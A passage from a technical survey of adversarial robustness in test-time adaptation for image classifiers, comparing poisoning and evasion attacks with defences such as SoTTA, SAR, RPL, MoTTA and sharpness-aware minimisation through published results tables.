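| Sharpness | 82.6 | 83.4 | 60.5 |
| Sharpness and confidence threshold | 82.3 | 83.5 | 68.7 |
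| Sharpness and class balance | 82.2 | 84.3 | 77.7 |
| All three | 82.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |

Under attack, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to sample selection raised accuracy by 43.6 points, while adding selection to sharpness-aware minimisation raised it by only 1.1. The larger gain overstates how well flat weights defend against DIA, because selection alone was already about 12 points behind the combination without an attack. It scored 69.8% on the benign stream, 8.6 points below recomputing statistics without any learning. On benign images with Gaussian noise, it scored 20.7%, below the unadapted model's 26.0%.

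Some of the further fall to 40.9% may also have causes other than the attack. The attacked stream was twice as long, which gave an unstable method twice as many updates during which it could collapse. Results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of around 30 points on zoom blur and frost. A version with class balance but neither the threshold nor the sharpness-aware step rose from 66.4% on the benign stream to 70.0% under attack.

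Gong and colleagues also did not report a version of SoTTA that recomputes its statistics from each batch, so their ablation can't show whether the sharpness-aware step or the moving averages stopped DIA. They did vary the averages' momentum m between 0.05 and 0.3, with negligible effect. SAR's losses on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C suggest that sharpness-aware minimisation is not enough without the averages.

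Moving averages weaken the attack on the statistics, but they may make entropy minimisation less stable, because the network no longer recentres its activations on each batch. Wu and colleagues had seen adaptation fail when they kept the training statistics and updated only the affine parameters. SoTTA's sharpness-aware step may prevent such a collapse, and RoTTA's slowly changing teacher may do so in a different way. SoTTA would then need the sharpness-aware step to work at all, but the step would not be what blocks the attacker. This interpretation fits most of the results above, though no experiment in the paper tests it directly.

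### Malicious samples that look confident

Park and colleagues examined SoTTA's parts separately, against an attacker who knew the adaptation method and the labels of the benign images. They put 40 malicious samples in each batch of 200 and measured the entropy and gradient norm of every image. The malicious samples clustered at low entropy and small gradients.

Both properties undermine the reasoning behind SoTTA. A confidence threshold removes images with uncertain predictions, but the model's predictions on these malicious samples had high confidence. The samples made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards, with either SoTTA's threshold or ETA's entropy filter. The 99.98% exclusion rate in Gong and colleagues' preliminary study therefore doesn't hold for malicious samples.

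The sharpness-aware step is meant to limit the effect of large gradients, but the malicious samples did not produce them. Park and colleagues concluded that the step does not make the model robust to these samples. Their attack worked through the statistics and, like most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, ignored the parameter update when optimising the malicious images, so it was not optimised to produce large gradients. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence about attacks that target the affine parameters.

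Park and colleagues also tested moving averages alone, with no memory, no sharpness-aware step and no parameter updates. The averages gave the current batch a weight of 0.2, as in SoTTA. The table shows the success rate of a targeted attack, in percent, when the attacked batch followed only benign ones.

| Benchmark | Malicious samples in 200 | Recomputed statistics | TENT | SAR | SoTTA | Moving averages alone |
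|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 21.5 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 64.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 |

Moving averages alone did about as well as all of SoTTA, and slightly better on two of the three benchmarks. This is the best available evidence that the averages provided most of SoTTA's protection against attacks on the statistics. SAR was more vulnerable than TENT on both CIFAR sets. It did much better than TENT on ImageNet-C, but the attack still succeeded in almost two thirds of trials.

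A single attacked batch is an easier case for moving averages because the earlier batches they draw on are clean. Yet when Park and colleagues put malicious samples in every CIFAR-10-C batch, attacks succeeded about as often as with a single attacked batch, at 21.2% against SoTTA and 16.1% against moving averages alone. A targeted attack targets a different image and label in each batch, so the distortions need not add up in one direction.

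Under the indiscriminate attack, SoTTA had a clearer advantage on ImageNet-C, where the error on benign images was 66.1%, compared with 73.2% for moving averages alone. At least part of this gap probably comes from better adaptation rather than better defence, since SoTTA is also much more accurate than recomputed statistics on a benign ImageNet-C stream. On CIFAR-100-C, moving averages alone had the lower error, at 46.9% compared with 48.3% for SoTTA.

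### Pruning and a stricter measure of flatness

In 2025, *Test-Time Adaptation on Noisy Data*, by Zhou, Tian and colleagues, introduced MoTTA, which keeps SoTTA's confidence threshold and class-balanced memory but adds a second filter and a second measure of flatness.

The new filter addresses the problem that a model's confidence is unreliable under distribution shift. MoTTA makes a pruned copy of the network by removing the convolutional channels with the smallest weights, then runs each image through both versions. Let z be the image's features in the full network, z′ its features in the pruned one, and wᵢ the classifier's weight vector for class i. The score is

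max over i of |∠(z, wᵢ) − ∠(z′, wᵢ)|

where ∠ is the angle between two vectors. If pruning changes the angle to "cat" from 60 to 72 degrees and changes every other angle by less, the score is 12. In one experiment, MoTTA accepted images with scores below 17. The idea is that pruning disturbs the features of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones, even when the model mislabels the familiar image.

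Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on ImageNet-R mixed with SSB-hard, a set of photographs whose classes are not in ImageNet. A confidence threshold of 0.33 let through 43,376 images, of which only 44.6% came from ImageNet-R. The pruning filter let through 33,943, of which 68.1% came from ImageNet-R. Both filters together let through 21,059, of which 64.2% came from ImageNet-R. This share was slightly lower than with pruning alone, and more than a third of the accepted images were still unwanted.

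MoTTA's loss adds two flatness terms to the entropy H:

R₀ = max H(θ + ε) − H(θ),  where ‖ε‖ < ρ₀

R₁ = ρ₁ max ‖∇H(θ + ε)‖,  where ‖ε‖ < ρ₁

R₀, the sharpness that SAR and SoTTA reduce, depends on how much the entropy can rise nearby, while R₁ depends on how steep the entropy surface can be nearby. The two differ on a surface with small, rapid ripples. For example, suppose entropy varies with a single weight θ as 0.01 sin(100θ), plus a constant. At θ = 0, with both radii equal to 0.05, entropy can rise by only 0.01, but the slope reaches 1, so R₁ is 0.05. A further term in the loss penalises distance from the source parameters.

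Zhou and colleagues used two image sets as noise, SSB-hard and NINCO, both from classes outside ImageNet. The table shows percent error on the benign images.

| Benign images | Noise | TENT | SAR | SoTTA | MoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | SSB-hard | 61.7 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-C | NINCO | 63.0 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet-R | SSB-hard | 59.7 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-R | NINCO | 60.5 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
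| ImageNet-Sketch | SSB-hard | 70.6 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | NINCO | 70.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 66.8 |

MoTTA had the lowest average error throughout, but the stricter measure of flatness, R₁, contributed little. Removing it raised the error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Removing the pruning filter raised the error by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and removing the penalty on distance from the source parameters raised it by 0.7 to 1.5. Removing the old confidence threshold raised it most, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, even though the threshold was worse than the pruning filter at separating wanted from unwanted images.

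None of the reported experiments included an attacker. The unwanted images were ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, and nobody had altered them to pass the filters or distort the batch-norm statistics. MoTTA's results therefore support its use on noisy streams, but they provide no evidence about poisoning.

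## 2023–2026: whether flat weights protect a perturbed input

Evasion attacks perturb the same image that the model misclassifies. They don't need a shared batch or a weight update, so a defence that resists poisoning may not resist evasion. SAM could still help, because a network whose loss barely changes when its weights shift might also tolerate small shifts in its inputs.

### A changed input as a change of weights

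Consider a linear layer that turns an input x into Wx. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the output moves by Wδ. A change E in the weights moves the output by Ex, and one choice of E has exactly the same effect as the attack:

E = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖², which has length ‖Wδ‖ / ‖x‖

For example, a single output with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4) has the value 11. Adding 0.1 to both inputs raises it to 11.3. Changing the weights to (1.036, 2.048) with the original input, a shift of only 0.06 in length, also gives 11.3. If the network's output for the original input is correct under every weight shift of that length, its output for the perturbed input is also correct.

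Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) based their argument in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* on the correspondence between the two methods. Both train against a small worst-case perturbation, which SAM applies to the weights while keeping the images fixed, and adversarial training applies to the images while keeping the weights fixed.

The correspondence is looser in practice. The matching weight shift E depends on the image, and an attacker can choose a different δ for each image, while SAM normally applies one weight shift to a whole batch. In deeper layers, δ is the change that the attacker's perturbation causes in the layer's input, which earlier layers may have greatly amplified.

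### A model with one robust feature

Zhang and colleagues also analysed a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p > 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of the other n features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

The first feature is called robust because a small perturbation can't change its sign. The other features are individually weak but informative together. An attacker who moves all of them by slightly more than η reverses what they indicate on average.

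A linear classifier is therefore harder to attack if it relies more on the first feature. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the ratio R of the first weight to the sum of the others, and derived its value for three kinds of training:

Standard training: R = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with budget ε: R × η / (η − ε)

SAM with a small radius ρ: approximately R × (1 + 2ρ²/3)

With η = 0.1, adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raises the ratio by 11%, while SAM with a radius of 0.01 raises it by less than 0.01%. SAM would need a radius of roughly 0.4 to match adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues accept that these results do not carry over directly to networks with many layers.

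### Robust accuracy after SAM training

The experiments tested real networks, trained from scratch on labelled images for 100 epochs. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, bringing the perturbation back within the allowed limit after each step. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients, so a model is less likely to appear robust merely because its gradients are uninformative.

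The table shows percent accuracy for a ResNet-18. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one colour level. AutoAttack could make a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 32/255, or about 0.6 of a colour level per value if spread evenly.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
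| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 29.5 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial, 128/255 overall | 89.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 57.5 |

SAM with the larger radius added 14 to 20 points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. The gain is real, but the paper's headline comparison overstates it by starting from a network trained with Adam, which had only 3.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas ordinary SGD already reached 11.4%. The gain was also smaller on other architectures. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on the ResNet-18, 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. The paper reports 47.8% for ρ = 0.3 in one table and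 57.8% in another, so small differences between radii are not reliable.

The main limitation is that the perturbation budgets are small. Most attacks on adapting models allow changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, eight times the PGD budget here. Even at 1/255, the network trained with ordinary SAM at ρ = 0.4 misclassified more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most, but their own results with milder adversarial training weaken that case. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with an overall budget of 16/255 reached 74.3% clean accuracy and 57.9% under AutoAttack, while SAM with ρ = 0.5 reached 77.8% and 30.1%. Adversarial training was therefore 3.5 points less accurate than SAM on clean images but almost 28 points more accurate under attack. SAM needs much less computation, though, since adversarial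 training with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much as ordinary training.

### How far flatness can protect an image

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) had already connected flatness with robustness in adversarially trained networks, but it considered flatness of the loss on attacked images, which SAM does not use.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) concluded that flatness implies local but not global robustness. For a model to resist larger perturbations, its loss has to curve sharply as inputs move away from the data. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

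Flatness alone is not enough even for the local guarantee. Walter and colleagues used a flatness measure to calculate a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation should raise an image's loss by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample in which three training examples all have the input 1, but two are labelled "1" and one "0". The best model gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. The slope of its average loss is zero only because the slopes for the individual examples cancel. Moving the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

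Opazo's corrected bound restores the missing slope:

increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + (D² / 8) ‖d‖²

Here d is the change in the network's last hidden features, g is the gradient of the loss on this image alone with respect to those features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. For small perturbations, the first term dominates. On five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the slope term missing from the certificate was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term included in it.

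The counterexample concerns one certificate and does not contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured. However, it suggests a weakness that SAM may share, because SAM's uphill step depends on the slope of the batch's average loss, where the slopes for individual images can also cancel.

### Why the gain may not reach an adapting model

Zhang and colleagues trained every weight for 100 epochs with correct labels. SAR updates only the affine parameters, without labels, and makes one small update per batch, so 50,000 images in batches of 64 allow at most 782 updates.

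The argument from the linear layer requires that every entry of W can change, so it does not hold when only the affine parameters are updated. The scale γ and offset β apply to a whole channel, so two positions in a channel with equal activations remain equal after any change in γ and β. An attacker can raise one activation and lower the other, which no shift in that layer's affine parameters can reproduce. Tolerance of affine shifts therefore covers only a small part of the changes that perturbing an image can cause.

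The loss is a more serious difference, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong. If an attack makes the model confidently call a dog a cat, SAR's entropy filter accepts the image and the update reinforces the mistake. RPL's loss barely reduces the weight of the wrong label either. Both methods therefore help least in the flat, confidently wrong regions that Walter and colleagues describe.

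Adaptation also starts from a source model that usually has very little robustness. If the model predicts before it updates, any protection would have to build up over earlier batches, and a SAR reset would discard it.

### Adapting models under evasion

No published test of SAR or RPL against evasion attacks is known. Wu and colleagues and *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* attacked RPL, and Su and colleagues attacked SAR. But all three studies measured harm to predictions on inputs the attacker had not altered.

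Koziak and Guo (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. They tested TENT, EATA and plain pseudo-labels with a confidence threshold of 0.9 on a ResNet-18 with batch norm. The attacker, which had no access to the deployed model, trained a surrogate on labelled images similar to the test images and used it to prepare perturbations of up to 8/255.

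The three datasets each contain four domains. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; VLCS combines four photograph collections; and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the domains, first with no attack and then with every image in the stream perturbed.

| Method | PACS, clean | PACS, attacked | VLCS, clean | VLCS, attacked | OfficeHome, clean | OfficeHome, attacked |
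|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.1 | 37.6 | 75.3 | 21.5 | 62.6 | 7.3 |
| TENT | 85.3 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 25.1 | 63.2 | 9.5 |
| Pseudo-labels | 84.0 | 26.0 | 72.5 | 20.5 | 55.5 | 8.2 |
| EATA | 82.8 | 27.5 | 68.7 | 26.1 | 62.0 | 11.1 |
| Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 58.1 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 37.9 |

Adaptation had no consistent effect on robustness. Under attack, TENT did better than the unadapted model in six of the 12 domains and worse in the other six. It raised accuracy on cartoons from 22.9% to 35.6% and lowered it on photographs from 59.3% to 40.8%. Neither EATA's filter nor the confidence threshold protected nearly as well as an adversarially trained source model, though that model was much less accurate on clean images.

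Part of the damage in these figures may come from poisoning rather than evasion, because the attacked images also supplied the batch-norm statistics and drove the updates. The attacks were prepared on a surrogate model, so adaptation may help in some domains simply by moving the target model further from the surrogate. An attacker who knew the current weights could probably do more harm.

### Adversarial training without labels

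In *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) aimed to make a model resist perturbed inputs, which SAR and RPL were not designed to do. They started with a model that had no special robustness and fine-tuned a copy, the student, on unlabelled images from the new environment. The original model was the teacher, and its probabilities served as soft pseudo-labels.

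Write t(x) and s(x) for the teacher's and student's probabilities on an image x, and x′ for a perturbed version within the budget. KL(a‖b) measures how far the probabilities b are from a. The team compared two losses:

Self-consistency: KL(t(x)‖s(x)) + β max KL(s(x)‖s(x′))

Teacher-anchored: KL(t(x)‖s(x)) + β max KL(t(x)‖s(x′))

In both cases, the first term keeps the student accurate on clean images, the second makes it robust, and β sets the balance between them. The maximum is over perturbed images.

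The self-consistency loss was unstable because of its second term. The student can reduce that term by correcting its prediction on the perturbed image or by moving its prediction on the clean image towards the wrong one. The student isn't robust at the start, so the two predictions differ greatly and the resulting gradients can quickly spoil its predictions on clean images. The non-robust teacher stabilised the method because, with the teacher's prediction as the reference, only the student's prediction on the perturbed image can move.

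Bianchettin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of noise, blur and colour changes, using a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. At their stronger level of corruption, raising β from 6 to 12 reduced the self-consistent student's clean accuracy from 56.6% to 46.7%, and its robust accuracy from 26.7% to 23.3%. The anchored student's clean accuracy stayed between 63% and 65%, and its robust accuracy rose from 33.2% to 34.2%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 and β = 2, however, the anchored student reached 4.0% robust accuracy at the same level of corruption, compared with 7.2% for the self-consistent student.

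This result qualifies what RPL's experiments suggested about teachers. RPL worked best when a copy of the student replaced the teacher at every step, but its student never trained on perturbed images. The teacher in the 2026 study also adapted through its batch-norm statistics, but it was not involved in the adversarial training.

True labels were not always an advantage. At the stronger corruption level, TRADES, a standard adversarial method, reached 48.4% clean and 25.9% robust accuracy when fine-tuned with labels, while the anchored student reached 62.1% and 31.5%. Plain adversarial training with labels had the highest accuracy of the three on both measures, at 66.5% and 32.2%.

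However, the procedure differs greatly from ordinary TTA. The student trained for 30 epochs, with five attack steps per update, which is much more training than one pass over a live stream would provide. The main CIFAR-10 results also used corrupted versions of images that the source model had already trained on with labels. When the team instead used half of the test set, 5,000 images that the model had not trained on, the anchored student's accuracy at β = 6 fell to 42.7% on clean images and 16.3% under attack. The self-consistent student's accuracy fell to 32.0% and 2.7%. Both the smaller set and the unfamiliar images could have contributed to these drops.

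### Checking pseudo-labels against real ones

A wrong pseudo-label can do extra damage in adversarial training because the method uses it both to create the attack and to correct the model. If the model labels a dog "cat", the attack makes the image less like a cat, perhaps more like a dog, and training then teaches the model to answer "cat" anyway.

Soni and Dutta (2025) addressed this in *Toward Improving Robustness and Accuracy in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, in a setting where labelled source images remain available. Each round of their method has two updates. The first trains the network on perturbed target images with confident pseudo-labels and penalises it if the perturbation changes which regions of the image it responds to. The second weights the pseudo-label loss according to how the first update changed the loss on the labelled source images.

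On PACS, with a PGD budget of 2/255, a model adapted without adversarial training had 81.4% clean and 11.9% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on unrefined pseudo-labels raised these to 81.9% and 70.0%, and the full method reached 87.4% and 76.7%. Unrefined pseudo-labels were therefore enough for most of the gain in robust accuracy.

Refinement still helped in a harder test, which used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and adapted the model from photographs to sketches. Robust accuracy was 59.6% with unrefined labels, 63.2% with only the penalty on shifting attention, 67.7% with only the refined labels and 74.3% with both. An operator who uses RPL or SAR can't copy the refinement step because it needs the labelled source images, which are unavailable in TTA.

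### Defences for CLIP-type models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. Most of its recent test-time defences process each image separately and do not change the network's weights, so they avoid poisoning but provide no evidence on whether flat weights help. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which add a second perturbation to the incoming image to undo the attacker's. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extended the idea with MAC, which counterattacks several altered copies of the image and averages the predictions.

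The reported gains can be large. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* tests a large CLIP model on eight datasets, using 100 PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.0% without a defence, 4.3% with TTC, 49.6% with R-TPT, which tunes the text prompt for each image, and 61.4% with MAC. On a smaller model, MAC's robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0% when it did not slightly rotate, shift and scale its copies of each image.

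In the usual evaluation, though, the attacker targets CLIP without the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) justifies this as a realistic case in which attackers have the public model but don't know what protects it. An adaptive attacker would include the defence when computing the attack. Against MAC, the attacker would generate the altered copies and counterattacks at every step, then adjust the original image to raise the loss of the averaged prediction.

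Results against stronger attacks are less encouraging. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found that existing defences of this kind deteriorate sharply as attacks strengthen. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's internal representation of the image, reports "nontrivial" robustness to adaptive attacks and better results than other test-time defences. For ordinary image classifiers, Bianchettin and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which many adaptive defences did no better than static ones once the attacks were designed for them. MAC's 61.4% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who knows about the defence.

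## 2024–2025: the same defences under more realistic and stronger attacks

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows, in both poisoning and evasion attacks. Few real attackers would have everything Wu and colleagues gave theirs: the model's current weights, the other images in the batch and, for the version of the attack that degrades every benign prediction, the true labels of those images.

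Two groups gave the attacker less information and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Su and colleagues hid the current weights and the other users' images, and wrote that TTA methods are more robust than earlier work implied. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, hid only the labels and found that an attacker can do about as much damage without them. Much of the disagreement arises because the first attack had to work mainly through the affine parameters, while the second could also use the shared batch-norm statistics.

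### An attacker who sees only their own images

In the protocol that Su and colleagues call realistic test-time data poisoning, the grey-box attacker submits images while the model adapts, and every query counts towards the attack's budget.

The experiments placed malicious batches between benign ones, so for TENT, RPL and SAR, the malicious batches could harm benign images only by changing the affine parameters. The protocol is therefore a better test of SAR's sharpness-aware step and RPL's loss than the earlier attacks, which mostly bypassed both.

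Because the weights are hidden, the attacker keeps a surrogate, which starts as a copy of the source model. After each malicious batch, the attacker trains the surrogate to match the class probabilities that the service returned. The attacker uses this surrogate to prepare the malicious images, keeping the mean and covariance of their features inside the network roughly the same as those of the unaltered originals. The aim is for whatever the model wrongly learns from the malicious images to carry over to ordinary ones.

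Su and colleagues justify the constraint with an argument from learning theory. If malicious and benign images have the same distribution, an attack that raises the average loss on the malicious images will also raise it on the benign ones. But this premise is too strong, because it also implies that the model would misclassify benign images as often as malicious ones before it had learned anything from the attack. The constraint only matches two summary statistics in the intermediate layers, which is a much weaker condition, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

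The attack has two versions. The high-entropy version makes the model spread its probability over the wrong classes, which tends to produce large updates. The low-entropy version makes the model confident in one wrong class, so that the image passes an entropy filter. Across images, this version also spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes, because some TTA methods discount images from classes that appear too often.

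### What happened to SAR and RPL

The table shows percent error on benign images at the highest severity, with malicious batches spread evenly through the stream. For comparison, Su and colleagues adapted two older attacks, DIA and TePA, to the same rules. TePA only maximises uncertainty. The table also includes CoTTA because it proved hard to attack. CoTTA uses a slowly changing teacher that averages past versions of the student.

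| Benchmark and attack | TENT | RPL | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, no attack | 19.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, DIA | 26.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, TePA | 33.8 | 22.4 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, high entropy | 73.9 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, low entropy | 54.1 | 52.0 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C, no attack | 60.3 | 47.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
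| CIFAR-100-C, high entropy | 92.1 | 91.7 | 37.9 | 56.1 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, low entropy | 73.9 | 76.7 | 47.3 | 43.3 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet-C, no attack | 63.5 | – | – | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-C, high entropy | 78.0 | – | – | 72.6 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet-C, low entropy | 68.0 | – | – | 64.3 | 66.4 |

The claim that TTA is more robust than people had thought holds for the older attacks. Without access to benign images, DIA raised SAR's error on CIFAR-10-C by only half a point. The claim does not hold for the new attacks, at least when they target the simpler methods, because TENT and RPL ended up with far higher error than the unadapted model's 43.8%.

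RPL's loss gave almost no protection against the two new attacks. Against TePA on CIFAR-10-C, RPL did much better than TENT, which agrees with what *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* found with its original version of that attack. Against the new attacks, the difference shrank to about two points or less, and on CIFAR-100-C RPL did worse than TENT under the low-entropy attack.

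The low-entropy result follows from the formula for generalised cross-entropy, which barely reduces the weight of a confident wrong label. The high-entropy result is more surprising, because RPL does reduce the weight of uncertain labels, but not by enough to make their influence small. If the attack succeeds completely and the model divides its probability equally among the nine wrong classes, the pseudo-label has p = 1/9. With q = 0.8, it keeps only 17% of its cross-entropy gradient. But that gradient is large, so the remaining gradient on the labelled class's score is still about 0.15 in magnitude, about three times that for a label with p = 0.95.

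SAR did much better on CIFAR-10-C. Its highest error in the table was 26.8%, well below the unadapted model's. When Su and colleagues concentrated the malicious batches in a short period, the error rose only to 27.5%. But on CIFAR-100-C, the high-entropy attack raised SAR's error from 31.6% to 56.1%, above the unadapted model's 46.2%. On ImageNet-C, SAR's error rose by 11.3 points and TENT's by 14.5, though both stayed below the unadapted model's 82.1%.

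Nobody tested SAR's parts separately under this attack, so it is hard to say which of them protected it. The reset may explain the result on CIFAR-10-C. It had probably fired very often on that dataset in Gong and colleagues' experiments, and a model that keeps discarding its updates will also discard the harmful ones. The reset should fire less often with 100 or 1,000 classes, and SAR did lose more there. The comparison with EATA, which also filters by entropy but takes ordinary gradient steps, doesn't suggest that the sharpness-aware step helped against the high-entropy attack. On CIFAR-100-C, EATA lost 5.7 points under that attack and SAR lost 24.5, though SAR did better than EATA under the low-entropy attack.

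### How realistic the restrictions were

The protocol limits what the attacker knows but allows a strong attack in other ways. Half of the stream was malicious, and each pixel value could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 76/255), almost ten times the usual budget of 8/255. Su and colleagues argue that heavy corruption makes such noise less noticeable, but that would not help an attacker whose images are supposed to look clean.

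The attack had little effect on SAR when the attacker controlled a smaller share of the stream. The table gives percent error on CIFAR-10-C for the more damaging of the two attacks in each case.

| Malicious share | TENT, no attack | TENT, attacked | EATA, no attack | EATA, attacked | SAR, no attack | SAR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7 | 39.2 | 18.0 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| 20% | 20.4 | 62.2 | 17.8 | 28.3 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
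| 50% | 19.7 | 73.9 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 18.9 | 26.8 |

This is SAR's best result in any of the poisoning experiments, but it comes from the dataset where the reset is most likely to interfere.

Hiding the current weights gave little protection against an attacker who used the surrogate. Under the low-entropy attack on CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error was 38.1% when the attacker used only the source model, 54.1% with the surrogate and 56.8% with the true current weights. For SAR, the figures were 21.9%, 26.8% and 27.4%. The surrogate depends on the service returning class probabilities, so a service that returned only the final label would presumably be harder to copy.

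The constraint on features mattered more. With it, the high-entropy attack raised SAR's error on CIFAR-100-C to 56.1%, compared with 31.7% without it, which is within a tenth of a point of the error under no attack. Ordinary evasion attacks transferred just as poorly as the unconstrained attack, so an image that fools the model is evidently not enough to poison it. Images prepared with AutoAttack raised SAR's error on CIFAR-10-C only to 19.6%.

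### Which safeguards helped

Su and colleagues also added safeguards one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. The table shows percent error on CIFAR-10-C.

| Version | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| With entropy filter | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| With filter and augmented copies | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| With filter, augmented copies and slow teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |

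The filter more than halved the error under the high-entropy attack but reduced it by only eight points under the other attack. It rejected any prediction with an entropy above 0.05 × ln 10, or 0.12, while SAR's rule would allow up to 0.92 on the same dataset. Even a filter much stricter than SAR's therefore lets through images that make the model confidently wrong.

Training the model to give consistent predictions on randomly altered copies of each image helped most against the low-entropy attack, probably because the alterations disturb the attacker's pattern. The slow teacher limits how far any one batch can move the labels that the student learns from. Under natural shift, by contrast, RPL worked best when a copy of the student replaced the teacher at every step. Such frequent updates improve the labels sooner, but also let the attacker influence them just as quickly.

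CoTTA uses both safeguards and lost less than two points to either new attack on the CIFAR sets. But on ImageNet-C, a simpler attack that maximises the ordinary classification loss raised its error from 63.0% to 68.8%, and to 72.4% when the malicious batches came close together.

### An attack without labels

Rifat and colleagues raised a different objection to DIA, which is that it needs the true labels of the incoming images. A malicious insider might see the batch and the current weights, but nobody at the service knows the true labels, because a service that had them would not need unsupervised adaptation. When Rifat and colleagues gave DIA the model's predicted labels instead, the attack almost stopped working, which they attribute to errors in the predictions.

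That explanation seems incomplete. The models were right on about four in five CIFAR-10-C images, so most predicted labels were also the true ones, and an attack that used them should have kept much of its effect. The predictions may have changed as the attack progressed, leaving it without a fixed target. Whatever the cause, the failure shows that this version of DIA was weak, and is little evidence of how well TTA resists an attacker without labels.

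Their replacement, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), uses features instead of labels. It relies on neural collapse, which other researchers described in 2020. In neural collapse, a network's last-layer features for each class gather tightly around the class average late in training, and these averages lie at equal distances from the average of all classes. The network then in effect classifies an image by finding the nearest class average.

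An attacker who accepts this account needs no labels. Suppose an image's features lie at distance 1 from the "cat" average and 3 from the "dog" average. Pushing the features far enough from "cat" changes the prediction, whatever the image shows. Since most predictions were already right, most changes make them wrong. FCA alters the malicious images so that the benign images' features move away from their predicted class averages, towards the overall average of the batch, and away from where they were before the model adapted. The last goal accounted for most of the effect. On its own it raised SAR's error to 35.2%, compared with 37.3% for all three together.

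The main tests used batches of 200 samples, 20% of them malicious, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows a ResNet-32's percent error on the benign CIFAR-10-C images across all severities.

| Attack | Recomputed statistics | TENT | EATA | SAR | SoTTA |
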